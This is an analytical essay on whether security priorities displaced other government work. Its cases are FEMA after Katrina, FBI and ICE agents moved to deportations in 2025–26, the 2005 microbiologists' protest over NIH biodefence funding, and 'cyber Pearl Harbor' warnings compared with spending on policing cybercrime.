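FEMA's earlier record supports the senators. The agency responded slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent and terrorism was not a national priority. It also kept preparing for hurricanes after it joined the department. In July 2004 it ran an exercise with Louisiana officials in which an imaginary storm flooded New Orleans, but they hadn't finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck.

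Many of the deaths also had causes that a better FEMA could not have removed. The levees, designed by the Army Corps of Engineers, failed because of faults in their design and construction, and many residents had no car to leave in. The focus on terrorism probably made the federal response slower and less organised, but it is hard to say by how much, because Brown's leadership and FEMA's limited capacity would have caused serious problems anyway.

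### Agents reassigned to deportations in 2025 and 2026

President Trump made mass deportation a law enforcement priority when he began his second term in January 2025. He was keeping a campaign promise rather than responding to a sudden catastrophe, but the change moved staff in the same way as the 2002 order. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had about 6,100 deportation officers. By August 2025, about 42,000 other people were helping them, including roughly 28,000 from federal agencies, according to Cato Institute figures in Mother Jones' *Trump’s Deportation Machine Has Diverted Some 42,000 Crime Fighters From Other Tasks* (2025). Many helped only part-time, so other work lost less than the equivalent of 42,000 full-time staff.

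Figures for how many FBI staff moved to immigration work differ because they measure different things. The Intercept's *FBI Redirected a Quarter of Staff to Target Immigrants* (2026) used bureau records showing that 279 employees were working on immigration before Trump took office and more than 6,500 the following September. The "quarter" in its title is the 9,161 of 38,000 employees who worked on immigration at any time in between, even briefly. Rivera, Markoff and colleagues (2025), in *FBI reassignments to immigration enforcement may impact counterterrorism, corruption investigations*, reported separate FBI figures given to Senator Mark Warner, which showed nearly 25 per cent of agents working on immigration, and up to 45 per cent in some large offices. According to the Daily Herald, that count includes only agents who spent at least half their time on immigration, so it is better evidence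 of a large transfer than The Intercept's "quarter".

An audit found that agents at Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that investigates smuggling and other crime, spent about 31 per cent less time on one of their older duties, investigating fentanyl, in the 2025 fiscal year. That time had been rising until 2024. Their time on immigration enforcement rose by 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 per cent. Alvarez reports in *Fentanyl investigations and seizures dropped during Trump’s immigration crackdown, federal watchdog says* that they opened 24 per cent fewer fentanyl investigations and seized 39 per cent less of the drug. One team of seven drug investigators shrank to two or three.

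Seizures also depend on how much fentanyl smugglers bring in, so they are weaker evidence than the hours. The branch's total criminal arrests rose that year, according to figures in the Latin Times, although its drug arrests fell by about 11 per cent. The displacement affected particular kinds of investigation, not all criminal work.

Some other declines may have more to do with policy than with staffing. *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026) reports that fines for breaches of money-laundering rules fell by 54 per cent in 2025 and investigations of tax schemes by 63 per cent. The reassignments probably contributed, but the administration also wanted less enforcement against some business crimes. In February 2025 it paused prosecutions under the main American law against bribing foreign officials, which did not require reassigning any agents.

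The FBI told The Intercept that it continually reassesses its resources and moves them where they are needed. It did move some agents back to counter-terrorism after the United States bombed Iran in June 2025. But the shortage spread to counterintelligence, which had been the bureau's second priority in 2002. By October 2026 the counterintelligence squads had been cut deeply because of the focus on immigration and violent crime, according to Lucas (2026) in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*.

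### Why the older duties were easy to cut

The FBI could not quickly replace the agents it moved after 2001. It had 9,138 field agent positions in 2000 and 9,276 in 2004, a rise of 1.5 per cent, while the number assigned to terrorism and intelligence grew by 1,013. In July 2025 Congress approved about $170 billion for immigration and border enforcement, but thousands of FBI staff were still working on immigration in September. ICE had the money by then but needed time to hire and train its own officers.

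A shortage of agents can't fully explain the fall in white-collar prosecutions, especially in later years. TRAC's *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* (2013) reports that the FBI grew by nearly a quarter, from 11,097 agents in 2001 to 13,812 in 2012. Yet white-collar prosecutions from FBI cases in 2013 were on course to be 45 per cent lower than ten years earlier. By then the bureau could have rebuilt its fraud squads, but its leaders had chosen to use the agents elsewhere.

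The wording of the order also mattered. An instruction to follow up every terrorism lead sets no limit on how many agents the work may take, so

agents left for crime = all agents − agents needed for every terrorism lead.

If an office of 100 agents has enough terrorism leads to occupy 30, the other 70 can work on crime. If frightened people then phone in enough tips to double the number of leads, only 40 can, even if most of the new tips are worthless. An order to assign 30 agents to terrorism would have forced managers to choose the best leads.

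Neither high priority nor dedicated funding was enough to keep FBI agents on other criminal work. Public corruption was the bureau's top criminal priority, but it still lost agents. Congress had given the FBI a yearly sum for investigating health care fraud since the late 1990s, but between 2000 and 2003 the bureau moved about 120 agents off that work. Federal auditors found in 2005 that the FBI could not show that it had spent all the money as intended. A protected minimum has to cover staff as well as budget, and someone has to check that it is being met.

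Postal inspectors, who investigate crimes involving the mail, largely escaped the reassignments of 2025. The Postal Inspection Service had neither sought nor received powers to enforce immigration law, which probably helped, since the government could not simply order inspectors to make immigration arrests. The service transferred nine inspectors, less than 1 per cent, to a Homeland Security task force, and 39 others helped with cases with some connection to immigration. Government Executive's *Postal inspectors aren’t being pulled away from mail crime investigations* (2026) reports that new white-collar cases rose from 693 to 1,100 in a year.

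Congress gave FEMA some protection of this kind in an October 2006 law. The law kept the agency inside the Department of Homeland Security but gave back most of the preparedness work it had lost and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions. It did not stop smaller transfers, though. In August 2025, during hurricane season, the department lent dozens of FEMA employees to ICE to help it hire deportation officers.

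## Biodefence money and the microbiologists' protest of 2005

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone began posting anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Congress responded by funding much more research on biological weapons through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory.

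The FBI had taken its extra counter-terrorism agents from other work, but Congress paid for the biodefence research with new money. We can therefore use this case to test whether new money is enough to prevent displacement. In 2005, 758 microbiologists protested that biodefence was displacing other research despite the new money.

About 95 per cent of NIH's biodefence spending went through one of its institutes, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. NIAID's biodefence budget rose from $42 million in the 2001 fiscal year to about $1.2 billion in 2003. Another $371 million for buildings brought NIH's total for 2003 to roughly $1.5 billion.

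### What the microbiologists counted

In *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, published in *Science* on 4 March 2005, Altman, Bassler and colleagues told NIH's director that biodefence was diverting money from projects that mattered more to public health. They called this a crisis for microbiology and warned that the next breakthroughs might happen outside the United States. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, organised the protest. The signatories had all received NIH grants in bacteriology or mycology (the study of fungi) or had helped to choose who got them.

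Ebright had searched NIH's records for three groups of grants. Those in the first group mentioned likely bioweapons agents, such as anthrax and plague. The second group dealt with model microorganisms, which scientists study to learn how cells work, and the third with other microbes that cause disease. He compared five fiscal years before the change in priorities with the period from October 2000 to January 2005, which was eight months shorter. The last column of the table adjusts for this difference.

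| Grants awarded | Oct 1995 to Sept 2000 | Oct 2000 to Jan 2005 | Change | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microorganisms | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

Bonnie Bassler of Princeton, one of the signatories, noted that anthrax had killed five people in 2001, while malaria, cholera and other infections kill millions. This is a strong argument about opportunity cost. The claim that biodefence money displaced other research rests on the two declines in the table.

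### NIH's objections to the count

NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) replied within two weeks with three objections to Ebright's figures. The simplest was that they compared periods of unequal length. Correcting for this makes the falls smaller but doesn't remove them. Even if NIH had awarded no grants in the last four months, the yearly rates would have fallen by 26 and 9 per cent.

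NIAID also objected to the database. Ebright had searched grant summaries for the names of diseases, but a summary can mention plague without the project studying the plague bacterium, so he may have overcounted bioweapons grants. NIAID's own count of its biodefence grants still rose from 82 in 2000 to an estimated 887 in 2005.

The third objection was the most damaging. NIH sends applications to panels of outside scientists, and Ebright's count covered only four of these panels. NIAID said that 21 panels reviewed its successful applications in bacterial physiology in 2000, and 30 did in 2004. If applications moved from the four panels to others, his count would show a loss even though the scientists still had their grants.

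In figures that NIH (2005) prepared for a meeting in May, awards from the four regular panels fell 46 per cent, from 222 in 2000 to 119 in 2004. But NIH had also sent many applications to temporary panels attached to the regular ones. Awards from both kinds of panel together fell 12 per cent, from 276 to 242. That total includes some biodefence grants, so awards for other research probably fell by more than 12 per cent.

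The losses were concentrated in basic research. Awards from the panels on microbial physiology and genetics fell from 119 to 86, while those from the panels on bacteriology and mycology hardly changed. Of the 33 lost awards, 18 were at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which pays for basic biology and had little to do with biodefence. Only five were at NIAID.

The timing also raises doubts, because awards from the physiology and genetics panels had already dropped to 97 in the 2001 fiscal year, which ended less than two weeks after the first anthrax letter. They recovered to 131 in 2003, when the biodefence money arrived, and fell sharply in 2004. The numbers are so small and uneven that any comparison depends heavily on which years are chosen.

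### Two baselines

NIAID answered the main charge by saying that without biodefence NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 and comparably less in later years. Anthony Fauci, its director, told reporters that the government had decided to spend the money on biodefence anyway, and that if NIH had refused it, another department would have spent it without NIH's usual system for choosing grants.

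Both sides could be right about their own figures because they used different baselines. The signatories compared the number of grants with the earlier number, while NIAID compared its budget with what it would have received if Congress had given the biodefence money to someone else. NIAID's baseline is better for judging whether the new money came out of the old budget. The signatories' baseline shows whether a particular field had shrunk, but not why.

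| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget, $ million | Other NIAID budget, $ million | Biodefence grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (estimate) | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

NIAID's non-biodefence budget grew by 52 per cent between 2000 and 2005, slightly faster than that of NIH as a whole. This is good evidence that the institute did not pay for biodefence by cutting its other work. But that other work included research on allergies, the immune system and HIV, and HIV took about a third of NIAID's whole budget. The total could therefore have risen while spending on basic bacteriology fell.

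The number of other grants also fell after 2003, although spending on them kept rising. The relationship is

number of grants = money for grants ÷ average cost of a grant.

Between 2003 and 2005, funding for these grants rose 9 per cent, from $1,483 million to $1,622 million. Their average cost rose 16 per cent, from about $426,000 to $495,000, so NIAID could fund 6 per cent fewer of them. NIAID blamed inflation, but prices didn't rise that fast, so the institute must also have been awarding larger grants.

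The table also makes the situation look better than it did to grant applicants, because it covers every grant NIAID was funding in a given year, including those awarded earlier, whereas Ebright counted awards. In 2004 NIAID was funding 3,376 grants outside biodefence but had awarded or renewed only 845 of them that year. A fall in awards takes several years to show up fully in the total.

### The end of NIH's budget boom

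Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then let growth slow sharply. Outside biodefence, NIH's budget grew by 9.7 per cent in 2003 but only 1.8 per cent in 2005. NIH blamed this slowdown for the decline in grants, both in bacteriology and across the agency.

A slowdown in budget growth can reduce new awards even if nobody cuts the budget. Suppose an institute spends 400 a year on grants that each last four years, and 100 becomes free every year as old grants end. If its budget rises to 440, it can spend 140 on new grants. If the budget then stays at 440, it can spend only 100 on new grants the following year, a fall of 29 per cent.

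Fang and Casadevall (2009), in *NIH Peer Review Reform*, wrote that American researchers were in the sixth year of a funding crisis. They thought the earlier growth in NIH's budget had made the crisis worse by creating commitments and attracting more scientists. The crisis explains the poor results in 2004 better than biodefence does, because it affected fields unconnected with anthrax. It can't explain a fall before 2003, when NIH's budget was still growing quickly.

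Congress might have slowed the growth less if it hadn't been spending so much on biodefence. In June 2005, three months after NIAID's reply, a House subcommittee removed $100 million for the Global AIDS Fund from the proposed NIH budget and added $97 million for biodefence research, NIAID reported. The amounts are close enough to look like a direct transfer, but this was only a proposal, and the fund pays for prevention and treatment abroad, not for microbiology.

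### Did researchers change fields?

Ebright and his colleagues complained that scientists and institutions, as well as money, were leaving ordinary microbiology. NIAID didn't deny this, but replied that researchers who moved into biodefence were still adding to knowledge of infectious diseases and that scientists always follow new questions.

Applications to the four regular panels fell from 723 in 2000 to 512 in 2004, which fits the complaint. But applications to the temporary panels rose by more, and some of those may have come from scientists whose work hadn't changed. Carol Gross, who studied the bacterium *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco, had kept her own grants but told the university that many excellent scientists had not and that young people found it very difficult to enter the field. Nobody seems to have followed individual researchers from one field to the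 other, which would have been the best test.

Biodefence grants weren't noticeably easier to get than others. In 2004 NIAID approved 25.9 per cent of biodefence applications and 23.5 per cent of others. Scientists still had a reason to move into biodefence, because the field was hiring and building laboratories.

Some of the apparent shift in funding was only a change of label. NIAID used biodefence money for research on tuberculosis, salmonella and shigella, all of which the signatories had listed as important to public health. Between 2000 and 2004 its spending on tuberculosis rose by 105 per cent and on shigella by 560 per cent. NIAID gave no dollar amounts, so the shigella increase may have been a small sum if spending started low.

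### The second letter and the meeting

On 17 March 2005, the day NIAID issued its reply, 77 of NIH's own scientists sent the director another letter criticising the agency's priorities. Michael Yarmolinsky of the National Cancer Institute organised it. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that the letter avoided blaming biodefence for the cuts in basic research. People inside NIH could evidently agree that basic microbiology was in trouble without accepting Ebright's explanation.

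Zerhouni agreed to meet both groups, and more than 50 members of the American Society for Microbiology attended the meeting on 3 May. According to *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities* (Ross, 2007), the open letter had asked for new programmes for basic microbial science, a definition of biodefence broad enough to include it, and panels that would judge both kinds of research together. NIAID had answered that ordinary panels already did this, although NIH's material for the meeting listed a separate group for bacterial biodefence agents.

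Two years later Ebright told Ross that "no substantive policy or funding changes" appeared to have followed. He was not a neutral judge, but NIAID had not conceded that anything needed correcting. In *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, published in *The Scientist*, Miller presented both sides' data and found the picture far from clear. The records support a narrower complaint than Ebright's. Some basic microbiology research lost grants, mostly for reasons other than biodefence, and biodefence probably drew some scientists away from such research.

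### The smallpox vaccination campaign

Local health departments give clearer evidence of displacement. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million military personnel and a similar number of civilian health workers against smallpox. The government planned to offer the vaccine to up to ten million emergency workers afterwards. Nobody had caught smallpox since 1978, but officials feared that Iraq or terrorists might have the virus.

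Fewer than 40,000 civilians volunteered for smallpox vaccination in 2003. The vaccine contains a live virus and can cause serious side effects, including inflammation of the heart, and at first there was no special compensation for people it harmed. Many hospitals and nurses thought the vaccine posed a greater risk than smallpox did.

Federal officials expected local health departments to pay for the campaign from bioterrorism grants they had already received. In a survey early in 2003 by the National Association of County and City Health Officials, many departments said they had postponed or cancelled other activities to work on the campaign, including preparations for other kinds of biological attack.

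The departments had a reason to emphasise the disruption because they wanted more federal money, and the campaign stalled within months. But their answers are believable because they had few staff to spare. The nurses who could run a smallpox clinic were often the same ones who vaccinated children and treated tuberculosis, and a grant couldn't provide more of them in a few weeks.

### Did biodefence research help against natural diseases?

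Supporters of biodefence promised that the research would also protect people from natural epidemics. Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues called this a "win-win" in *Biodefense Research* (2008). If they were right, public health might have gained even though some scientists lost grants. David Fidler, a law professor, disputed that the promised benefit was appearing, in one of two letters in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005). He agreed with the microbiologists that billions for anthrax wouldn't help in an influenza pandemic.

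Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) measured what the money had produced by counting scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections, as a comparison. The two biodefence fields gained papers and authors, and more institutions worked together. But each million dollars of American funding produced between a fifth and a half as many papers as before.

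Part of that loss came from the kind of work the government was paying for. Secure laboratories are expensive, new laws required checks on staff and samples, and a company that spends years making a vaccine may publish very little. The study therefore shows that biodefence papers became costly, but a count of papers can't measure how useful the research was in an epidemic.

Ebola provides the best evidence that biodefence money was useful. The virus infected few people before 2014, and nearly all of them were poor, so drug companies had little reason to work on it. American biodefence agencies paid for research because they feared someone might use it as a weapon. Vaccines had already protected monkeys before the West African epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people. A Canadian government laboratory invented the most successful vaccine, and American biodefence money helped to pay for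 its development. But it did not get a large human trial until about a decade after its invention, so discovering it early was not enough to have it ready when the epidemic began.

In a later trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, about a third of patients given either of two new antibody treatments died, compared with half of those given an older one. NIAID scientists had developed one of the new treatments, and an American biodefence agency had helped to fund the other. Without biodefence, these treatments would probably have arrived much later.

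Biodefence money's contribution to the COVID-19 response is harder to separate from that of other research. By 2005 NIAID was already using the money to study the coronavirus that causes SARS. Army scientists later helped test the drug remdesivir against Ebola, but it worked less well than the antibodies. In a large NIH trial, remdesivir shortened the typical recovery from COVID-19 from 15 days to 10, though a World Health Organization trial found little or no effect on deaths.

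The vaccines mattered much more. NIAID's Vaccine Research Center, which the government had set up to work on HIV, helped design the stabilised viral protein that several of them use. The messenger RNA technology in two of the main vaccines came from basic research as well as from companies and a military research agency. Ebright could reasonably cite this history as evidence for basic science, and Fauci as evidence for preparing in advance. The history gives little support to the idea that studying anthrax was a good way to prepare for a coronavirus.

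Biodefence spending had another clear success in 2022, when mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread through the United States. Doctors could use a safer smallpox vaccine that the government had supported for years. But a smallpox drug from the same programme did not heal patients' sores faster in later trials. In both cases the benefit depended on the next epidemic resembling a weapon the government had feared.

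### Biodefence loses its priority

In January 2026 NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said NIAID would shift from its traditional emphasis on HIV, biodefence and pandemic preparedness to more basic immunology and research on other infections that Americans have now. Managers told staff to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. Emerging diseases and biodefence together took about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget, not far below the 39 per cent that went to biodefence in 2005.

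Bhattacharya and senior NIAID officials argued that the institute's work had not prevented the pandemic or spared Americans a very high death rate. That is true, but the death rate might have been even higher without the research. Nahid Bhadelia, an infectious disease specialist at Boston University, replied that the earlier research had helped to produce vaccines in record time. She also objected to presenting the two kinds of work as alternatives, since people with chronic illnesses are in more danger during a pandemic.

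This reversal could eventually test the 2005 complaint. If biodefence had been holding back other research on infections, that research should grow when biodefence shrinks. It's too early to know whether it has grown. The 2026 fiscal year ended only eight months after the announcement, and several other changes at NIH make the effect hard to isolate.

Those changes have hurt grant applicants. CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026* compares that year with the one before, and Kim (2026), in *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped*, reports that NIH's nearly steady total budget hides much deeper disruption. One reason is that NIH has begun to pay for more projects in full at the start. A four-year grant with equal annual costs then takes four times as much from the first year's budget, which leaves less for other applicants. NIH spent $1.9 billion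 this way in 2026.

Safety rules have also stopped some research. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations about dozens of grants that NIH had suspended under a presidential order on dangerous biological research (ASM 2025). The society said the grants included work long seen as essential to public health. Neither the suspensions nor the new payment rules were related to moving money from biodefence to common infections.

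Some of NIAID's money may go to military biodefence. The Department of War and NIH's *Interagency Agreement*, which became public in September 2026, allows NIH to transfer funds to the military office responsible for chemical and biological defence. The office would spend the money on drugs, tests and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases and weapons. In the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (2026), Representative Rosa DeLauro said this could divert billions of dollars that Congress had provided for research on diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and HIV.

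*Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds* (Donovan, 2026) points out that the agreement sets no upper limit and covers all of NIH, not just NIAID. But no money moves until NIH places a specific order, and the government has not published any orders. If NIH places large orders, Fauci's 2005 defence will not apply to them, because the money will come out of NIH's existing budget.

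## "Cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings and everyday cybercrime

Since the 1990s, American officials have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would do as much damage as Japan's attack on the American fleet in 1941. Critics say these warnings brought money and authority to the military and intelligence agencies while online fraud and extortion went largely unpoliced. Unlike the microbiologists who protested about biodefence, these critics have no count of lost grants, so testing their claim requires combining budgets and crime figures from several sources.

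### Twenty-five years of warnings

The security consultant Winn Schwartau coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying to Congress in 1991, according to the Journal of Information Warfare's *Winn Schwartau*. Two break-ins in 1994 made officials take the idea more seriously. The McCrary Institute's *Reflections on Executive Order 13010* describes how intruders attacked an air force laboratory's computers and Russian thieves moved more than $10 million out of Citibank. The Citibank theft was an ordinary crime committed by new means, so cybercrime helped prompt the warnings that supposedly distracted people from it.

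Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, gave the best-known warning in an October 2012 speech in New York called *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*. He said attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the worst case, they would do several of these at once, alongside a physical attack. Panetta agreed that hackers who stole identities and business secrets were a real threat, but said "the even greater danger" went beyond crime. His main evidence was Shamoon, a virus that had recently wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

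In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, communication scholars at the University of Utah, traced the phrase from 1991 to 2016. Throughout that period, it nearly always referred to catastrophic physical damage from an attack on critical infrastructure, such as power stations and water systems. The warnings came mainly from government officials, who were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence, but journalists passed them on uncritically.

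### The sceptics' case

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" that an act of war must be potentially lethal, force an enemy to do something and serve a political purpose. No known cyberattack met all three conditions. Rid classed the attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are older than computers. This is a useful correction to talk of war, but it is partly a matter of definition, since a blackout that killed hospital patients would be a disaster whether or not it counted as war.

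In "Loving the Cyber Bomb?" (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, compared the warnings to the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, when officials also asked the public to trust secret intelligence. They expected defence contractors and members of Congress to benefit from the alarm, and wanted the government to publish its evidence before it spent or regulated more. Panetta's speech didn't satisfy such critics. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* pointed out that security websites had already published the newly declassified information in it.

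### Three different things the warnings might have displaced

Lawson argued in 2011 that doom scenarios were pushing policy towards military control. He cited proposals for an "Internet kill switch" and the creation of Cyber Command, the Pentagon's organisation for computer warfare. He thought maintaining and modernising ordinary systems would protect people better.

In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton pointed to a different neglected danger, Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. They called the continuing warnings "a dangerous distraction" that had left the country unprepared for that interference. They quoted James Lewis, a security analyst, who said the focus on infrastructure had created a "cyber Maginot Line", a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

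The election is weak evidence of distraction, because some officials were paying attention to the right threats. Lawson and Middleton themselves note that the director of national intelligence had told Congress beforehand that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. The FBI noticed Russian hackers in the Democratic National Committee's network in September 2015 and called the committee, but the technician who answered doubted that the caller was really an agent.

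The complaint that governments were neglecting cybercrime came mainly from people who study it. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told the BBC in 2012 that the British government should spend less on monitoring communications and "drain the swamp by arresting people". Infosecurity Magazine's *Governments spend too much on cyber surveillance* reports the Cabinet Office's reply that it already had the right balance between defending British interests and pursuing criminals. Third Way, a Washington think tank, later argued that American policy put too much emphasis on protecting networks and too little on catching the people who attack them.

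### What cybercrime costs and who pays to stop it

Anderson's remarks followed *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), a study that Britain's Ministry of Defence had requested. An earlier government-commissioned report from Detica, part of the arms company BAE Systems, had put the cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion a year, a figure few experts believed. Most of that total came from supposed losses to companies from espionage and stolen business secrets. Anderson, Barton and colleagues found no obvious basis for these figures and left them out of their study.

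They then compared the losses with the cost of protection. Some of their worldwide estimates are in the table.

| | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Companies' general defences | 10,000 |
| Users' costs of cleaning up infected computers | 10,000 |
| Antivirus software | 3,400 |
| Fixing flaws in software | 1,000 |
| Law enforcement | 400 |

Many of these numbers are little better than educated guesses, but companies' defences cost about 25 times as much as policing, a gap too wide for the uncertainty to matter much. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while everyone else probably spent more than $1 billion blocking spam. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the world should certainly spend far more on catching criminals and perhaps less on antivirus software and firewalls.

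Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and reached much the same conclusion. They report that surveys of victims had by then confirmed that about half of all property crime was online.

The studies show that policing was badly underfunded, but most of the protective spending in the table was private. Companies and households bought antivirus software because they feared thieves, and they would not have given the money to the police instead. Anderson and colleagues considered whether fear had distorted the spending, as it may have with terrorism, but concluded that economics and politics mattered more.

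A thief in Russia can steal small sums from thousands of people in dozens of countries. Each local police force then has too few victims to make the case a priority, and none can arrest the thief without Russia's help, which it has often not given. In a burglary, the local police have the power to search the suspect's house.

Anderson and colleagues describe one way in which exaggeration did harm policing, though the inflated claims were about crime, not war. Security companies and others persistently overcounted fraudulent websites and types of malicious software. Some police forces concluded that the problem was too big to tackle, although a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents.

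### Military and police budgets

In 2012, Panetta said the Pentagon was spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the FBI, the Secret Service and other federal agencies spent about $100 million on enforcing cybercrime laws. The Pentagon's figure was at least 30 times as large. For 2025, the Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion for "cyberspace activities", a broader category.

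This is a strong argument about opportunity cost, but the comparison doesn't show that the police would otherwise have got the money. And much of the Pentagon's money protects its own networks, which Panetta said intruders probed millions of times a day.

The warnings probably helped the Pentagon get its money. Stone's *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command* quotes a Yale scholar who thought the speech had conveyed the urgency to members of Congress, whose support Cyber Command needed. But warnings alone hadn't been enough. A long-time critic writing in The Register (2006) saw little sign that people who had warned of cyberterrorism after the 2001 attacks had made much money from it. The Pentagon set up Cyber Command after a foreign intelligence service got into its classified networks in 2008, reportedly through an infected memory stick.

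Law enforcement budgets didn't shrink to pay for any of this, at least in the years that Third Way's *Reader’s Guide to Understanding the US Cyber Enforcement Architecture and Budget* covers. Funding for the main federal bodies stayed level between 2017 and 2019, with a few increases. The Trump administration did propose ending funding for an institute that trains local police and judges to handle digital evidence. The institute had $4 million and needed about $35 million to run at full capacity. The guide doesn't connect the proposal to military spending.

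Britain offers a clearer comparison because a single programme paid for both kinds of work. The government spent £650 million of new money on cybersecurity over four years from 2011, and planned to put around half of it into capabilities based mainly at GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency. Anderson and colleagues report that the police received an extra £30 million over a similar period, which roughly tripled what they spent on cybercrime. The intelligence side got more than ten times as much, but the police gained too. If ministers had worried more about fraud, the police might have had a larger share, or there might have been no programme at all.

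Online crime kept growing. Americans made 49,711 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2001 and 1,008,597 in 2025 (FBI, *2025 IC3 Report*, 2026). Reported losses in 2025 came to $20.9 billion (FOX 7 Austin, *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*, 2026). Complaints rose partly because more people use the internet and know where to complain. But CyberScoop (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report anything, so the true losses are higher.

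Few cybercriminals get caught. Third Way estimates that only three in every 1,000 malicious incidents in the United States lead to an arrest. The share of criminals caught must be higher, since one gang can be responsible for thousands of incidents, but it would have to be much higher to deter crime.

These figures are more consistent with both dangers growing and the police falling far behind than with attention to one danger displacing attention to the other. The FBI did lose hundreds of fraud investigators after 2001, but they went to counter-terrorism. Its 2002 list of priorities put cyberattacks and high-technology crime together in third place, above every other kind of crime.

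### How doom messages affect audiences

Some advocates exaggerate deliberately. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson describes their frustration at being ignored and their belief that fear persuades people better than rational argument. Panetta later called his own warning a form of "shock therapy".

In 2016, Lawson and colleagues studied one such message, *American Blackout*, a drama about a cyberattack that cuts off the country's electricity. They analysed what viewers wrote on Twitter during the National Geographic Channel's 2013 broadcast. According to Greco's *Does Fear Work*, some viewers became more concerned and saw more urgency in improving cybersecurity. Lawson and colleagues worried that such stories could also make people fatalistic.

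This study was observational, unlike the large experiment on climate doom messages. Viewers chose whether to watch and post, and no comparison group saw a calmer programme. The study also did not examine whether viewers cared less about fraud afterwards, so it offers little evidence about displacement. Renaud and Dupuis found in *Cyber security fear appeals* that researchers disagree about whether frightening messages help at all. Such messages generally change behaviour more when they also describe something effective people can do, which a film about national collapse may not.

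American polls show no sign that fear of foreign cyberattacks had made people indifferent to cybercrime. Gaskew's *Cyber Enforcement in Four Key States* (2019) cites a Pew survey in which Americans ranked cyberattacks from abroad as the country's top threat, ahead of terrorism. Third Way's *A Roadmap to Strengthen US Cyber Enforcement* reports an August 2019 poll of 1,685 likely primary voters, in which 92 per cent said it was important for the next president to make reducing cybercrime a top priority. However, it is easy to call a problem important, and respondents didn't have to choose between cybercrime and foreign attacks.

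### Volt Typhoon and shared defences

The sceptics were right that officials had offered little evidence, but evidence has since appeared. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. In 2023 Microsoft and American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese government, whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water companies. The agencies said in February 2024 that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Because the hackers had little reason to spy on a water company, the agencies concluded that they were preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict. China denies involvement.

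Volt Typhoon confirms that other governments want the ability Panetta described. Nobody has shown that it caused a blackout or a death, so it doesn't establish that they would dare to use that ability or would succeed if they did. Still, it makes preparations for such an attack harder to dismiss as a response to an imaginary danger.

Defenders of the spending add that the same precautions work against spies and criminals. The attackers in the Ukrainian case got in with deceptive emails, which criminals also use. Volt Typhoon's hackers used stolen passwords and hid their activity by routing it through old office and home routers that no longer received security updates. Updating equipment and requiring a second proof of identity at login would hinder both spies and criminals. The FBI also did police work against a foreign state when it got a court's permission to delete the Volt Typhoon hackers'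 software from hundreds of American routers.

The overlap is smaller for fraud. Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams, $2.1 billion to fake technical support and $929 million to false romances in 2025, according to the FBI. Victims of these crimes usually send the money themselves, so defending power stations against attack does not protect them.

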